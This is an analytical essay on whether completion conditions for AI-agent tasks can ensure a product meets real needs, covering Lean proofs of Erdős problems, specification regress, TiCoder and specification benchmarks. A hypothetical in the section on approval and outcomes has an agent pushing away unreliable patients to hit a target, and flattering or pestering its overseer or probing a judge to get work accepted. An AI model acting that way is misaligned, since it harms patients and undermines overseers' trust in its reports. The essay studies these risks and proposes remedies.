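Mathematics is probably the best place to find a serious task in which passing the check meets the whole need. In Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program tests each step against the rules of logic. Almost the only domain assumption is that the checker works. Nobody has to read the proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines, but somebody has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, because Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended.

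An episode in late 2025 shows how much can depend on that. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began listing them in early 2023, at first for his own use (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He put the list online, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project has translated many of the problems into Lean. The company Harmonic built an AI system, Aristotle, to write Lean proofs. On the last Friday night of November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle several of the open problems and went to bed. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, he recalls that when he woke, he learned by email that Aristotle had solved problem 124.

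The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each base has a list of its powers. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once.

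In the version that Aristotle proved, every list begins with 1, so the lists for 3, 4 and 7 begin 1, 3, 9; 1, 4, 16; and 1, 7, 49. The version in a 1996 paper by Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li starts each list at a higher power, so the 1s are missing. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, which is necessary without the 1s because if every base were even, every sum would be even too.

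The problem is easy because each list starts at 1. When the lists are merged in increasing order, a standard result guarantees that no number gets skipped if each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. Let u be any entry. For a base d whose next unused power is q, the powers already used add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1); with base 3, for example, 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 = (27 − 1)/2. Since q is at least u, that base contributes at least (u − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the bases together contribute at least u − 1, as the result requires. If the lists started at the bases instead of at 1, the guaranteed sum would drop by one for each base, and the argument would fail.

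Lean had accepted the proof, so the discussion that followed was mostly about the statement. Nguyễn (2025) started the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's forum on 30 November by asking whether the result was a big deal. Within the hour Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that before everyone went crazy, someone who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom answered a few hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But he added that there were two versions of the problem, that Aristotle had solved the easier one, and that its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper.

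The easier version comes from two problem collections published in 1997, shortly after Erdős's death. Alexeev, who had looked into the wording before concluding that the problem was solved, thinks Erdős probably intended a different formulation. Bloom was less sure. He suggested that Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also pointed out that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant what he wrote. The problem's website has since changed its statement, but only Erdős could have confirmed which version he meant.

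Mathematicians call a formal statement that misses its intended meaning a misformalization, and Alexeev found many. The formal version of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the slip. A careful reader could catch that error by comparing the Lean text with the English. Problem 56 had a genuine counterexample from 1994 with a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with parameters of about 2, because the written conjecture omitted a condition that people had more or less taken for granted. For problem 124, comparing the Lean text with the 1997 collections would not have revealed the issue, because the doubt was about the collections.

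AI provers can make misstated problems easier to find. A surprisingly easy solution gives people a reason to reread the question, and counterexamples from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, have often led people to correct the question. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AI agents that proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences and also found several misformalizations in the literature. But a misstated problem can also be hard, and then its solution will not look suspicious.

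Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models on 68 open conjectures from Erdős's problems, divides the work accordingly. A proof checker called Comparator judges the proofs. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI used automated translation for the rest. Bloom then read each translation to confirm that it faithfully represented the original problem. This reading is validation, but it happens once, before any model starts work, and covers a short text, so Epoch AI is in a much better position than the clinic.

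Even when a statement is faithful, proving it meets only the need to know whether it is true. Aristotle also proved problem 481, but people later found that David Klarner had solved it in 1982. Lean had accepted Aristotle's proof, which met the need for a proof but not for a new theorem. Buzzard had also asked about novelty on the forum, and somebody had to search the literature to find out.

### Drexler's bounded services

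In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could come to match and exceed human ability in every area as a collection of services, including services that develop new services. Nobody would need to build a single agent with long-term goals of its own. Each service would deliver a particular kind of result with bounded resources and time.

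Few of his examples are S-type. His translation example is P-type because no specification picks out the right translation of a paragraph, so a translation system approximates what competent readers would accept. The translation system becomes part of an E-type system when the clinic uses it to send reminders in Polish. Biomedical research as a whole is E-type because a new treatment changes what doctors do and which patients they see. The automation of AI research is also E-type because its products become tools for producing the next ones, but it contains S-type pieces, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. Limits on time and resources ensure that a service stops, but they don't make its task S-type.

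In Drexler's proposal, people decide which AI services to develop and use. Their reactions guide further development, with help from AI models that predict what people would approve of. He argued, for instance, that automating biomedical research does not require anyone to define human welfare. In Boehm's terms, each service can work to a specification while the people who commission it remain responsible for validation.

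That arrangement becomes harder to sustain if the people choosing among thousands of services rely on AI to advise them. Drexler answered that developers can optimise an advisory system for the quality of its advice without also optimising it to get that advice accepted. Somebody then has to judge the quality. Judging a Lean theorem may require reading a few lines, but judging advice on which treatment to develop can require following patients for years.

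## Arguments that a completion condition cannot cover validation

A completion condition can cover nearly everything the user needs when the task is to prove a theorem in Lean. But four arguments suggest that no completion condition, however carefully the clinic's manager writes it, can establish that the reminder service meets her need. Each argument faces a serious objection. Several of the objections rely on including the manager's approval or the number of missed appointments in the condition, which can give an AI agent a reason to influence the manager or to keep working.

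### The regress of criteria

1. A check compares a product with a criterion.
2. The comparison does not show that the criterion states the need.
3. To check the criterion, someone has to compare it with a further criterion, and the same doubt applies to that one.
4. A completion condition contains a finite number of checks.
5. So it always leaves some criterion unchecked, and passing it does not establish that the product meets the need.

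The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith illustrated the second premise with a small program in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. She adds that neither number may be 1, but the next version could return −1 and −14. The proof is sound each time. Smith concluded that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead. A failed proof does not show which description is wrong, and in practice people usually adjust both until they match.

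Engineers face the same difficulty with longer chains of specifications. In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Chambers (2020) called it an infinite regress. Correctness means compliance with an earlier specification, and most projects have a series of these, from the concept of operations down to the software requirements.

The obvious solution is to end the chain with a person. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, opens with a passage from the logician J. Barkley Rosser that lends this some support. Rosser asks how someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness could show that it is the same as his own vague feeling for it, and adds that a mathematician's intuition is "the final authority". The clinic's task could likewise end when the manager signs for the service. A program can check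 for a signature, and the manager does not need another document to know whether she is satisfied.

This objection defeats the regress, because the third premise is false if a person can compare the product directly with what she wants. How well her signature shows that the product meets her need depends on what the need is. If she ordered a picture for the waiting room and wanted one she liked, her honest approval is about the best evidence possible. But she ordered the reminder service to reduce missed appointments. She can watch the texts go out on Friday, sign honestly, and still have 120 missed appointments at the end of the month.

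Who signs off on the work also matters. Smith imagined a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. Each person could approve the work of the person below without anyone asking whether the program makes peace more likely.

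### Evidence about the world

1. Whether a product meets its need depends partly on facts about the world outside it.
2. A completion condition can examine only some of the circumstances in which people will use the product.
3. The product can pass in all of these and fail in others.
4. So passing the condition does not establish that the product meets the need.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals back to the station. Smith argued that a proof that the warning program met its specification would probably not have exposed the problem, because both the program and the specification would have relied on a model of the world that left out these reflections.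 He made the same point about simulations, which also rely on models.

Smith answered the objection that the designers should have thought of the moon by imagining a contract for a refrigerator, precise enough that the buyer would be happy with anything that satisfied it. The contract could specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and a limit of 200 watts. It would also have to rule out a cold plastic bag, and a refrigerator that throws things at whoever opens the door. Yet a good refrigerator would breach the temperature clause if somebody unplugged it. Human readers fill in these gaps with common sense, which Smith, writing in 1985, said computer programs lacked. A current language model would very likely guess that someone who wants to factor 14 doesn't want 1 and 14, so it can supply many of the conditions that a specification omits. This makes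 omissions less common, but neither a person nor a model can supply a fact that nobody has yet noticed.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping argument in *Program Verification* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract structure, so one can prove things about it by deduction, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause. He concluded that verification as a generally applicable and completely reliable guarantee of performance was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". Smith was concerned with whether the specification fits the world, but Fetzer's argument applies even if the clinic's order is perfect, because a proof about the reminder program cannot guarantee that a physical computer will send the texts.

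Fetzer's argument suggests an objection to the argument about validation. If verification cannot be certain either, uncertainty is no reason to think that a condition can cover verification but not validation. On this view, the two differ only in degree. Much of the response to Fetzer took a similar line. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published him, complained that he had misrepresented the goal of program verification as an absolute guarantee. Two years later, Fetzer set out his position more carefully in an online discussion (*Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, 1990). He wrote that proofs provide inconclusive evidence about performance and should be one method among several. Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, replied that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, and certainly not testing.

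The objection is right about certainty. If "establish" means "prove beyond any possible doubt", the argument's conclusion is true but also applies to nearly everything engineers do. But it doesn't follow that the difference is only one of degree, because a proof that the texts go out on time is no evidence that patients can come. If the manager is 60% confident that enough patients would come if reminded, and sees no other way to get missed appointments down to 90, no number of such tests and proofs should raise her confidence in meeting the target above 60%.

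The logician Jon Barwise made much the same distinction in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He defended program verification as applied mathematics, whose conclusions are as reliable as the fit between the model and the thing modelled. He thought this fit was unusually good for computers. But he treated whether the algorithm was right for the situation as a separate question. Answering it requires modelling the users, including what they believe and want, which he expected to be far harder than modelling a computer.

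A modern example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's resources) whose functions have all been formally verified. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) reports a project colleague's account of what the team still tests, including speed, code that the proofs assume is correct, and whether the interface offered to other programs is what was intended. The interface check is at least partly validation, and the team still needs it after one of the most thorough verifications anyone has carried out.

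So the argument works against completion conditions that consist only of proofs and tests against the specification. It doesn't exclude a condition that requires a trial with real patients. Such a trial would be finite and fallible, but it would provide evidence about whether the system meets the actual need.

### Wants that form during the work

1. Someone fixes the completion condition before the work begins.
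2. Users discover part of what they want only by seeing the work.
3. So the condition leaves out part of what they want.
4. So the work can meet the condition and still not be what they want.

Software engineers have an acronym for the second premise, IKIWISI, which stands for "I'll know it when I see it". The textbook chapter *Risk reduction through prototyping* describes a woman who is asked what the buyers in a purchasing department need from a system for tracking chemicals. She cannot describe it, but says she will know it when she sees it. By 2000, Boehm was listing IKIWISI among the developments that had unsettled the old practice of writing airtight requirements first. The slides *Shall we spiral?* (Sparrius, 2013) quote a stronger claim, that users cannot fully state their requirements in advance even in principle, because development changes their idea of what is possible.

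In his 1979 survey, Boehm reported that requirements changed by 25% during development on the average project at IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation. The sample covered roughly a million instructions of software a year. IBM set these requirements itself, so indecisive outside customers were probably not the main reason for the changes. But the figure does not separate changes based on what people learned by seeing the software from changes with other causes, such as new hardware or a competitor's product. It also does not measure how much the changes mattered, and Lane and Boehm (2007), in *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?*, warned that changes are not all equal.

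Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people changing their minds as they evaluated a language model's output. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated graders for such output. They recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, all of whom had built products on language models, and gave each up to 40 minutes with the tool. In the standard task, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The participants chose criteria for a good answer and marked answers as good or bad, thinking aloud as they worked.

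Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had started by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require this only of most names. Another noticed that some answers kept the "#" from hashtags while others gave just the name, and began to reconsider the rule about hashtags. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and concluded that people cannot completely settle the criteria before judging some output.

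Nine people in one short session cannot support a conclusion that strong. Most of them were working on a task that someone else had chosen and had no use for the names in the tweets, so they would understandably be unsure what they wanted. The change from "every name" to "most names" is also ambiguous. The two participants may have discovered that they had never needed every name to be a proper noun, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Only the first explanation would support the argument. The second would be a reason to be wary of user approval, since it would mean that mediocre work can lower a user's criteria to match it.

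The natural objection is that discovery can be scheduled. The manager could see a draft, revise her order, see another draft, and stop after three rounds. Winston Royce, an early writer on managing large software projects, recommended something similar. According to *History of Iterative and Incremental Development*, he advised teams building a new kind of program to deliver the second version rather than the first, and suggested a 10-month pilot for a 30-month project.

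A fixed number of rounds keeps the task bounded and will often be enough, depending on how quickly the manager settles on what she wants. Suppose her order has 100 provisions and she changes 25 of them after the first draft. If each later draft prompts a quarter as many changes as the one before, she will change about six after the second draft and one or two after the third, so three rounds are nearly enough. But if every draft gives her new ideas and prompts another 25 changes, the final version will be as far from what she wants as the first draft was.

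IBM's average fits both patterns. Shankar and colleagues suspected that more time would not have settled their participants' criteria, because the criteria depended on the answers participants saw, and any change to the prompt or the model produces new answers. They did not test this, and said that participants had too little time to go through many rounds. Criteria for a reminder service probably settle faster than criteria for a model's writing, because a text message has fewer ways to surprise the person who ordered the service.

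The manager could instead end the task after the first round in which she changes nothing. This comes closer to validation, because the task continues until she has stopped learning from the drafts. But nobody can say in advance how many rounds that will take, so the task is less bounded than it was with three rounds.

### Evidence that arrives too late

1. A task ends when its completion condition is met.
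2. Some evidence about whether the product meets the need appears only after people have used it for a while.
3. A condition cannot take account of evidence that does not yet exist.
4. So if the task ends before that evidence appears, its condition cannot cover validation.

The clinic could wait, and count the task as complete only after a month with no more than 90 missed appointments. This is a good objection. A single month might be lucky, and she would need enough months for an adequate sample, but for a service of this kind some practical period will probably do.

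Pointing out that things could always go wrong in a later month is a weak reply, because the manager's need has a time limit too. If she wants fewer missed appointments this year, a service that achieves this has met her need even if it fails in ten years.

Waiting is less useful when the decisive events are rare. Ten peaceful years at Thule would have given the Air Force plenty of evidence about false alarms but hardly any about whether the station could detect an attack. Smith made this point about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-shield plan of the 1980s. Its estimated ten million lines of software would, "God willing", never be tested in their real setting. Exercises could show how parts of such a system behaved, but only under someone's model of an attack.

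An observation period can also reveal that a product fails to meet the need only after the product has become harder to fix. Boehm thought that delivering a first version and tuning it as users reported problems would not work in general, because users develop routines to get around a product's faults, and those routines are then very hard to change. The first versions of some medical information systems were so far from acceptable to the doctors that the whole product was scrapped.

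The objection also leaves open what the agent does during the month. If the agent stops after its eight hours and the manager reads the count herself, its work is as bounded as before, and the month is part of her decision whether to accept that work. If the agent keeps working until the count is low enough, it has a month to affect the count.

### When approval or the outcome is inside the condition

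Suppose the manager takes the second course and the agent, which controls the clinic's booking page, is to continue until patients miss no more than 90 appointments in a month. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 monthly appointments belong to patients who miss 40% of theirs. These patients account for 40 of the 120 missed appointments, and the other 900 appointments account for 80. If the agent makes booking so awkward that the first group gives up, the clinic will record 80 missed appointments and the task will end. The change will not have led anyone to attend an appointment they would have missed, and patients will have lost 60 appointments they would have attended.

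Requiring approval leaves a similar loophole. If the task ends when the manager signs, the agent can get her signature by improving the service, but also by writing a confident report, choosing a flattering demonstration or asking her again when she is busy. Some of these other methods take much less work than finding a fault in the code that she would probably never notice.

This behaviour arises when a system chooses its actions by their expected effect on the completion condition, or when developers train it by reinforcing whatever has led to approval. A fixed script that sends texts and then waits for a signature has the same condition but will not try to charm anyone. Training can produce the behaviour without any plan to manipulate, because if flattery raises approval even slightly, repeated selection for approval will tend to favour it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o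 after the model, trained partly on users' ratings, had become too eager to please.

Including an outcome in the completion condition can also make the task longer than the manager intended. If the condition is that the count has reached 90 in one month, the agent may stop once that happens. If the condition is that missed appointments stay below 90, the agent always has something left to do, because next month's patients have not yet decided whether to come. Including the outcome brings the condition closer to the need, but it also extends the task to everything that affects the outcome, including the patients.

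### Judges, budgets and restricted access

One remedy is to have an independent judge, perhaps a second AI model, assess the work instead of the manager. This judge has no deadline to meet and has had no previous conversations with the agent. It can still make mistakes, and an agent that is allowed to keep trying can eventually submit flawed work that the judge wrongly accepts.

A separate test in the EvalGen study shows how large those errors can be. Two members of the team graded 100 product descriptions written by a language model and found 49 of them bad. EvalGen then used 16 of those grades to assemble a set of automated checks, which caught 73% of the bad descriptions and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On a second task, extracting information from 84 doctor-patient calls, EvalGen's checks caught only a third of the bad outputs. These results date from 2024, and newer models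 would probably do better.

With a judge like the one for product descriptions, a bad piece of work has a 27% chance of passing. If an agent submits five bad versions and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.73⁵, or about 79%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misses a certain kind of fault will tend to miss it again. An agent that learns from rejections could therefore have an even higher chance of getting bad work passed.

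A fixed budget helps. If the agent has only one submission, the chance of passing bad work goes back to 27%. A limit on time or money also guarantees that the task ends, even if the condition is never met. But a task that ends because the money has run out has not been validated, so the manager needs to know why it ended. The budget limits how much the agent can do to influence her, but it doesn't make influence any less effective than honest work. The client can also release the budget in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. Boehm (2000), in a report on the spiral model (a way of developing software in repeated cycles), compared this to stud poker, where players see a few more cards before deciding whether to put in more money.

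The remaining remedy is to keep the agent away from the judge. The agent delivers its work, receives no score and cannot send messages, and the judge sees only the product. This prevents nagging and makes it harder for the agent to learn the judge's weaknesses. It works less well if the product is meant to persuade, such as a report on how successful the service has been. When the judge assesses outcomes, the separation can't be complete. The manager can keep the agent from altering the attendance records, but the reminder service is useful only if it influences which patients attend.

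Separation also conflicts with how users discover what they want. The participants in the EvalGen study refined their criteria by reacting to output, and the manager would have to do the same. She could look at drafts and reply with a revised order but no grade. The agent would then learn what she wants without being told how close it is to finishing. It could still guess a good deal from her revisions, so withholding the grade reduces the incentive to please her but doesn't remove it.

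### The claim that survives

The claim that no completion condition can cover validation is false. A condition can cover validation when meeting the specification is all the user needs, as when someone wants the lowest common multiple of two numbers. It can also do so when the user wants something she likes and judges the result honestly. By ordinary standards of evidence, it can also do so when the product's effect appears within a period the condition includes and the agent cannot distort the measurement.

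A narrower claim still holds. If the need concerns what happens when people use the product, no condition evaluated before that use can establish that the product meets it. The same is true if the user has not yet formed some of the wants the product is supposed to satisfy. This applies to most of the programs Lehman called E-type, including the reminder service. For some of these tasks, a longer trial or more rounds of revision will establish whether the product meets the need without taking too much time or money. For others, such as a warning system built for an attack that may never come, no practical trial period is long enough. Even when the clinic can wait, the result is most trustworthy if the agent has already stopped work and someone else decides whether the count is good enough.

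## Turning what the user means into checks

The clinic's manager can stop the regress of criteria by comparing the finished service with what she wants. But that check comes late, and the service may be so large that she has time to look at only a small part of it. Several research groups have tried to collect the user's judgement earlier and in smaller pieces, by asking what the program should do in particular cases while the code is still easy to change.

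Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses the term "intent formalization" for the general problem of automatically translating what a user informally means into formal specifications that a program can check (*Intent Formalization*, 2026). His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that repeats and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically pick the first reading without asking. Lahiri calls the distance between what the user means and what the program does the "intent gap". The gap is as old as programming, but it matters more now that many people accept an agent's code without reading it. *Agentic AI for Software* (Roychoudhury, 2025) similarly describes working out the developer's intent as the core difficulty of software engineering.

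### Four kinds of specification

Lahiri arranges specifications by how much they can express. The more a specification covers, the harder it generally is for the user to inspect.

| Form | What it can express | How a computer uses it | What the user has to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The right output for one input | Runs the program on that input | One example |
| Code contract | A rule for every input, written in an ordinary programming language | Checks the rule whenever the program runs | A few lines of code, and whether they leave anything out |
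| Logical contract | Rules about all possible cases, including ones that no program could check by running through them | Tries to prove that the program always obeys the rules | Formal logic |
| Domain-specific language | The complete behaviour of one kind of program, such as a reader for network messages | Generates the program from the specification | The whole specification, in a specialised notation |

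For the duplicates request, a test might check that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives 1, 3, 4. Almost anyone can judge whether that is right, but it doesn't specify the result for any other list. Lahiri's code contract for the same reading has two rules. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. It is easy to miss that these rules allow the result itself to contain duplicates. A program that returned 1, 1, 3, 4 for the list above would satisfy both. The rules also allow any order.

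Logical contracts are no easier to read. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The contract should also have required every element in both lists to be in the result. An automated method exposed the omission by taking examples with known answers, altering the answers and checking whether the contract still accepted them. That method depends on somebody having already supplied the right answers.

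A system called 3DGen has translated the written standards for 20 network formats into a purpose-built specification language, and a compiler has generated provably correct code from those specifications. A specialist still has to decide whether each specification matches the intended meaning of the written standard.

### One question at a time

Lahiri and his colleagues designed TiCoder to make the most of a single test, the form of check that takes the least effort. They introduced it in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, describes a later version.

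1. The user describes a function in ordinary words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, without showing them to the user.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The score for a test is the smaller of the two groups, those that pass and those that fail, divided by the larger.
5. The user answers that the test is right, wrong, or about an input that should never occur. In one variant, she corrects a wrong test by typing the output she expects.
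6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict her answer.
7. It repeats the last three steps until it reaches a set number of questions or has no useful test left.
8. It returns the tests she approved and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a list of the patients to text about tomorrow's appointments. The model writes six programs and three tests.

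| Test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has one appointment, and the list is "Ana" | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana has two appointments, and the list is "Ana, Ana" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody has an appointment, and the list is empty | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

TiCoder shows her the second test. She rejects it because she thinks two texts would annoy people, so TiCoder removes the three programs that returned "Ana, Ana". Suppose two of the remaining three list Ana once and the other leaves her out. A plain "no" can't separate them, but if she types "Ana" instead, only the two correct programs are left.

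Her original order asked for one text for every appointment. A proof against that order would have favoured the programs she has just rejected, so her answer also corrects the specification. It took her a few seconds, and in Boehm's terms it is a small piece of validation.

### Fifteen programmers and two tests

Fakhoury's team tried the method on 15 people. More than half were PhD students, although Lahiri later called them all professional developers. Each participant did three short Python tasks. For each task, they read a description and had to pick the one correct program from up to five. They did one task with no tests, one after approving or rejecting two tests, and one after typing the expected outputs for two tests. Their answers about the tests removed some of the programs before they chose.

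| | No tests | Approve or reject | Type the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% and both decreases in mental load were statistically significant. The differences in time were not, nor was the difference between 40% and 64%.

This is a good result for two questions, but the study's conditions made it easier to achieve. The researchers had chosen tests that would catch one or two of the wrong programs. They had also described what the program should do, and they explained the description when asked. The study is therefore evidence that tests help people recognise a program that fits somebody else's description. People working out what they want from their own program may find the questions harder, and their criteria may change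 as they see more answers.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to type the answer typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues pointed out that if the model had proposed 3, some people might have approved that too. They recommended letting users skip a question, because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

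They also ran TiCoder on 591 benchmark problems with no people involved, using each problem's reference solution to answer the questions. On the larger of the two problem sets, GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67% of the time without TiCoder, 82% after one yes-or-no answer and 84% after five. A reference solution never gets confused about 1, 2, 4, 6, and they treated these figures as an upper bound. (Their abstract reports an average gain of about 46 points across all models, but the results in their main table average about 33.)

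Later work has mostly looked at asking questions in words. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) describes two such systems, ClarifyGPT, which looks for ambiguity in a request and asks about it before writing code, and ClarifyCoder, which trains a model to ask instead of guessing. It also provides a benchmark for the quality of the questions. Nobody seems to have settled which approach is more worthwhile. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test by how many times each must interrupt a developer to avoid a given number of errors. Lahiri's 2026 article still relies on the study of 15 people for evidence about people using TiCoder. He also notes that generating enough candidates to find the disagreements takes a lot of computation for large programs.

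### Scoring a whole specification

If a user can't answer hundreds of questions, the model has to write most of the specification itself. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this. Its benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An agent reads a problem in English and writes a logical contract for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. One part of the contract states which inputs are valid, and the other states which outputs are correct for each input.

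They call a contract faithful if it accepts exactly what the English problem statement allows. Nobody can check that for every possible input, so they test each contract on four kinds of examples. The examples below use the problem of finding a number's first position in a sorted list, where positions start at 0 and −1 means the number is absent.

| | Should accept | Should reject |
|---|---|---|
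| Inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted |
| Outputs for 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Looking for 24, answer −1 | Looking for 20, answer 3, when the first 20 is at position 1 |

A contract passes only if it gives the right verdict on every example, and a typical problem has more than 200 of them. (The two properties have names, but the literature disagrees about which is which. Agarwal's team call a contract "sound" if it rejects everything wrong, while Lahiri calls it sound if it accepts everything right.)

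The examples to reject come mainly from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break one another's programs. If a hack makes a program give a wrong answer, the contract should reject that answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote contracts that accepted everything they should on 77% of the problems, but they also rejected everything they should on only 58%.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its contracts passing. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts did not compile. The typical errors were leaving out a condition on the input, accepting wrong outputs (such as a rectangle that was not the best one), and rejecting correct outputs. Writing the contract was often harder than solving the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty contract, it solved 153 with a correct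 Python program.

A second reading by a model can still miss many faulty contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty contracts and approved 49 of them. A proof that code meets one of those 49 could be valid without establishing what the user meant, as with the mis-stated Erdős problem.

### Checks that copy the code

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 291 requirements from 13 real Python projects, rather than short, self-contained contest problems. An agent receives one requirement in English, the project's code and a program that is supposed to meet the requirement. The agent then writes checks and situations in which to run them. Zhong's team call the result a "validation harness", but it performs verification in Boehm's sense, because it compares code with a written requirement.

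The checks count as faithful if they accept the project's own program, reject a version that deliberately violates the requirement, and accept at least one other version that differs only in ways the requirement allows. The violations are subtle enough that the project's existing tests all miss them.

| Model | Rejected the faulty program | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
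| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

(Claude Opus 5 wrote the faulty versions and GPT-5.6-sol confirmed them, so two of the four models had helped to set the test. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the tasks and agreed with the models' decisions on 98% of them.)

Apart from missing the violation, the agents' most common error was to check for something the requirement did not include, usually because the program in front of them did it. Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents the faulty program as the example on 100 of the tasks, and told them to follow the requirement, not the code. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5's share fell from 52% to 21%. When Claude's checks rejected the faulty program, it usually concluded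 that the checks were wrong.

This is a problem for methods that infer intent from code. Roychoudhury describes an agent, AutoCodeRover, that infers what a program ought to do from the structure of the existing project. This approach is sensible when most of the project is right, and human programmers use it too. But if the fault is in the part the agent learns from, the inferred specification will include the fault.

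Both benchmarks can score faithfulness only because someone had already decided what counts as correct. Agarwal's team are right that they need no reference specification, but they rely on Codeforces' official tests and a checker for the outputs. Zhong's team rely on the project's own program. The clinic's manager has no such tests or checker, and she is ordering a program because she doesn't already have one that she knows does what she wants. Her request is also likely to be vaguer than a contest problem, so a model that scores 78% on Codeforces may well do worse for her, and she would have no way to score it.

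### Code and tests from the same model

If one model writes both the code and the tests, a misreading of the user's request can appear in both, and the tests will still pass. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people work with coding agents, argues that such tests are not independent evidence. The user now has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what she meant, which the paper calls "a lateral shift, not reduction" in effort.

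There is good evidence that a model's tests often share the errors in its code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five language models, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults. Tests they wrote from the description alone caught about 25%, which is a considerable improvement but still leaves most faults undetected. Asking the same model for more tests seems to help little. In one experiment in *Verification Trap* (2026), on choosing between candidate programs, extra tests from the original test-writer raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

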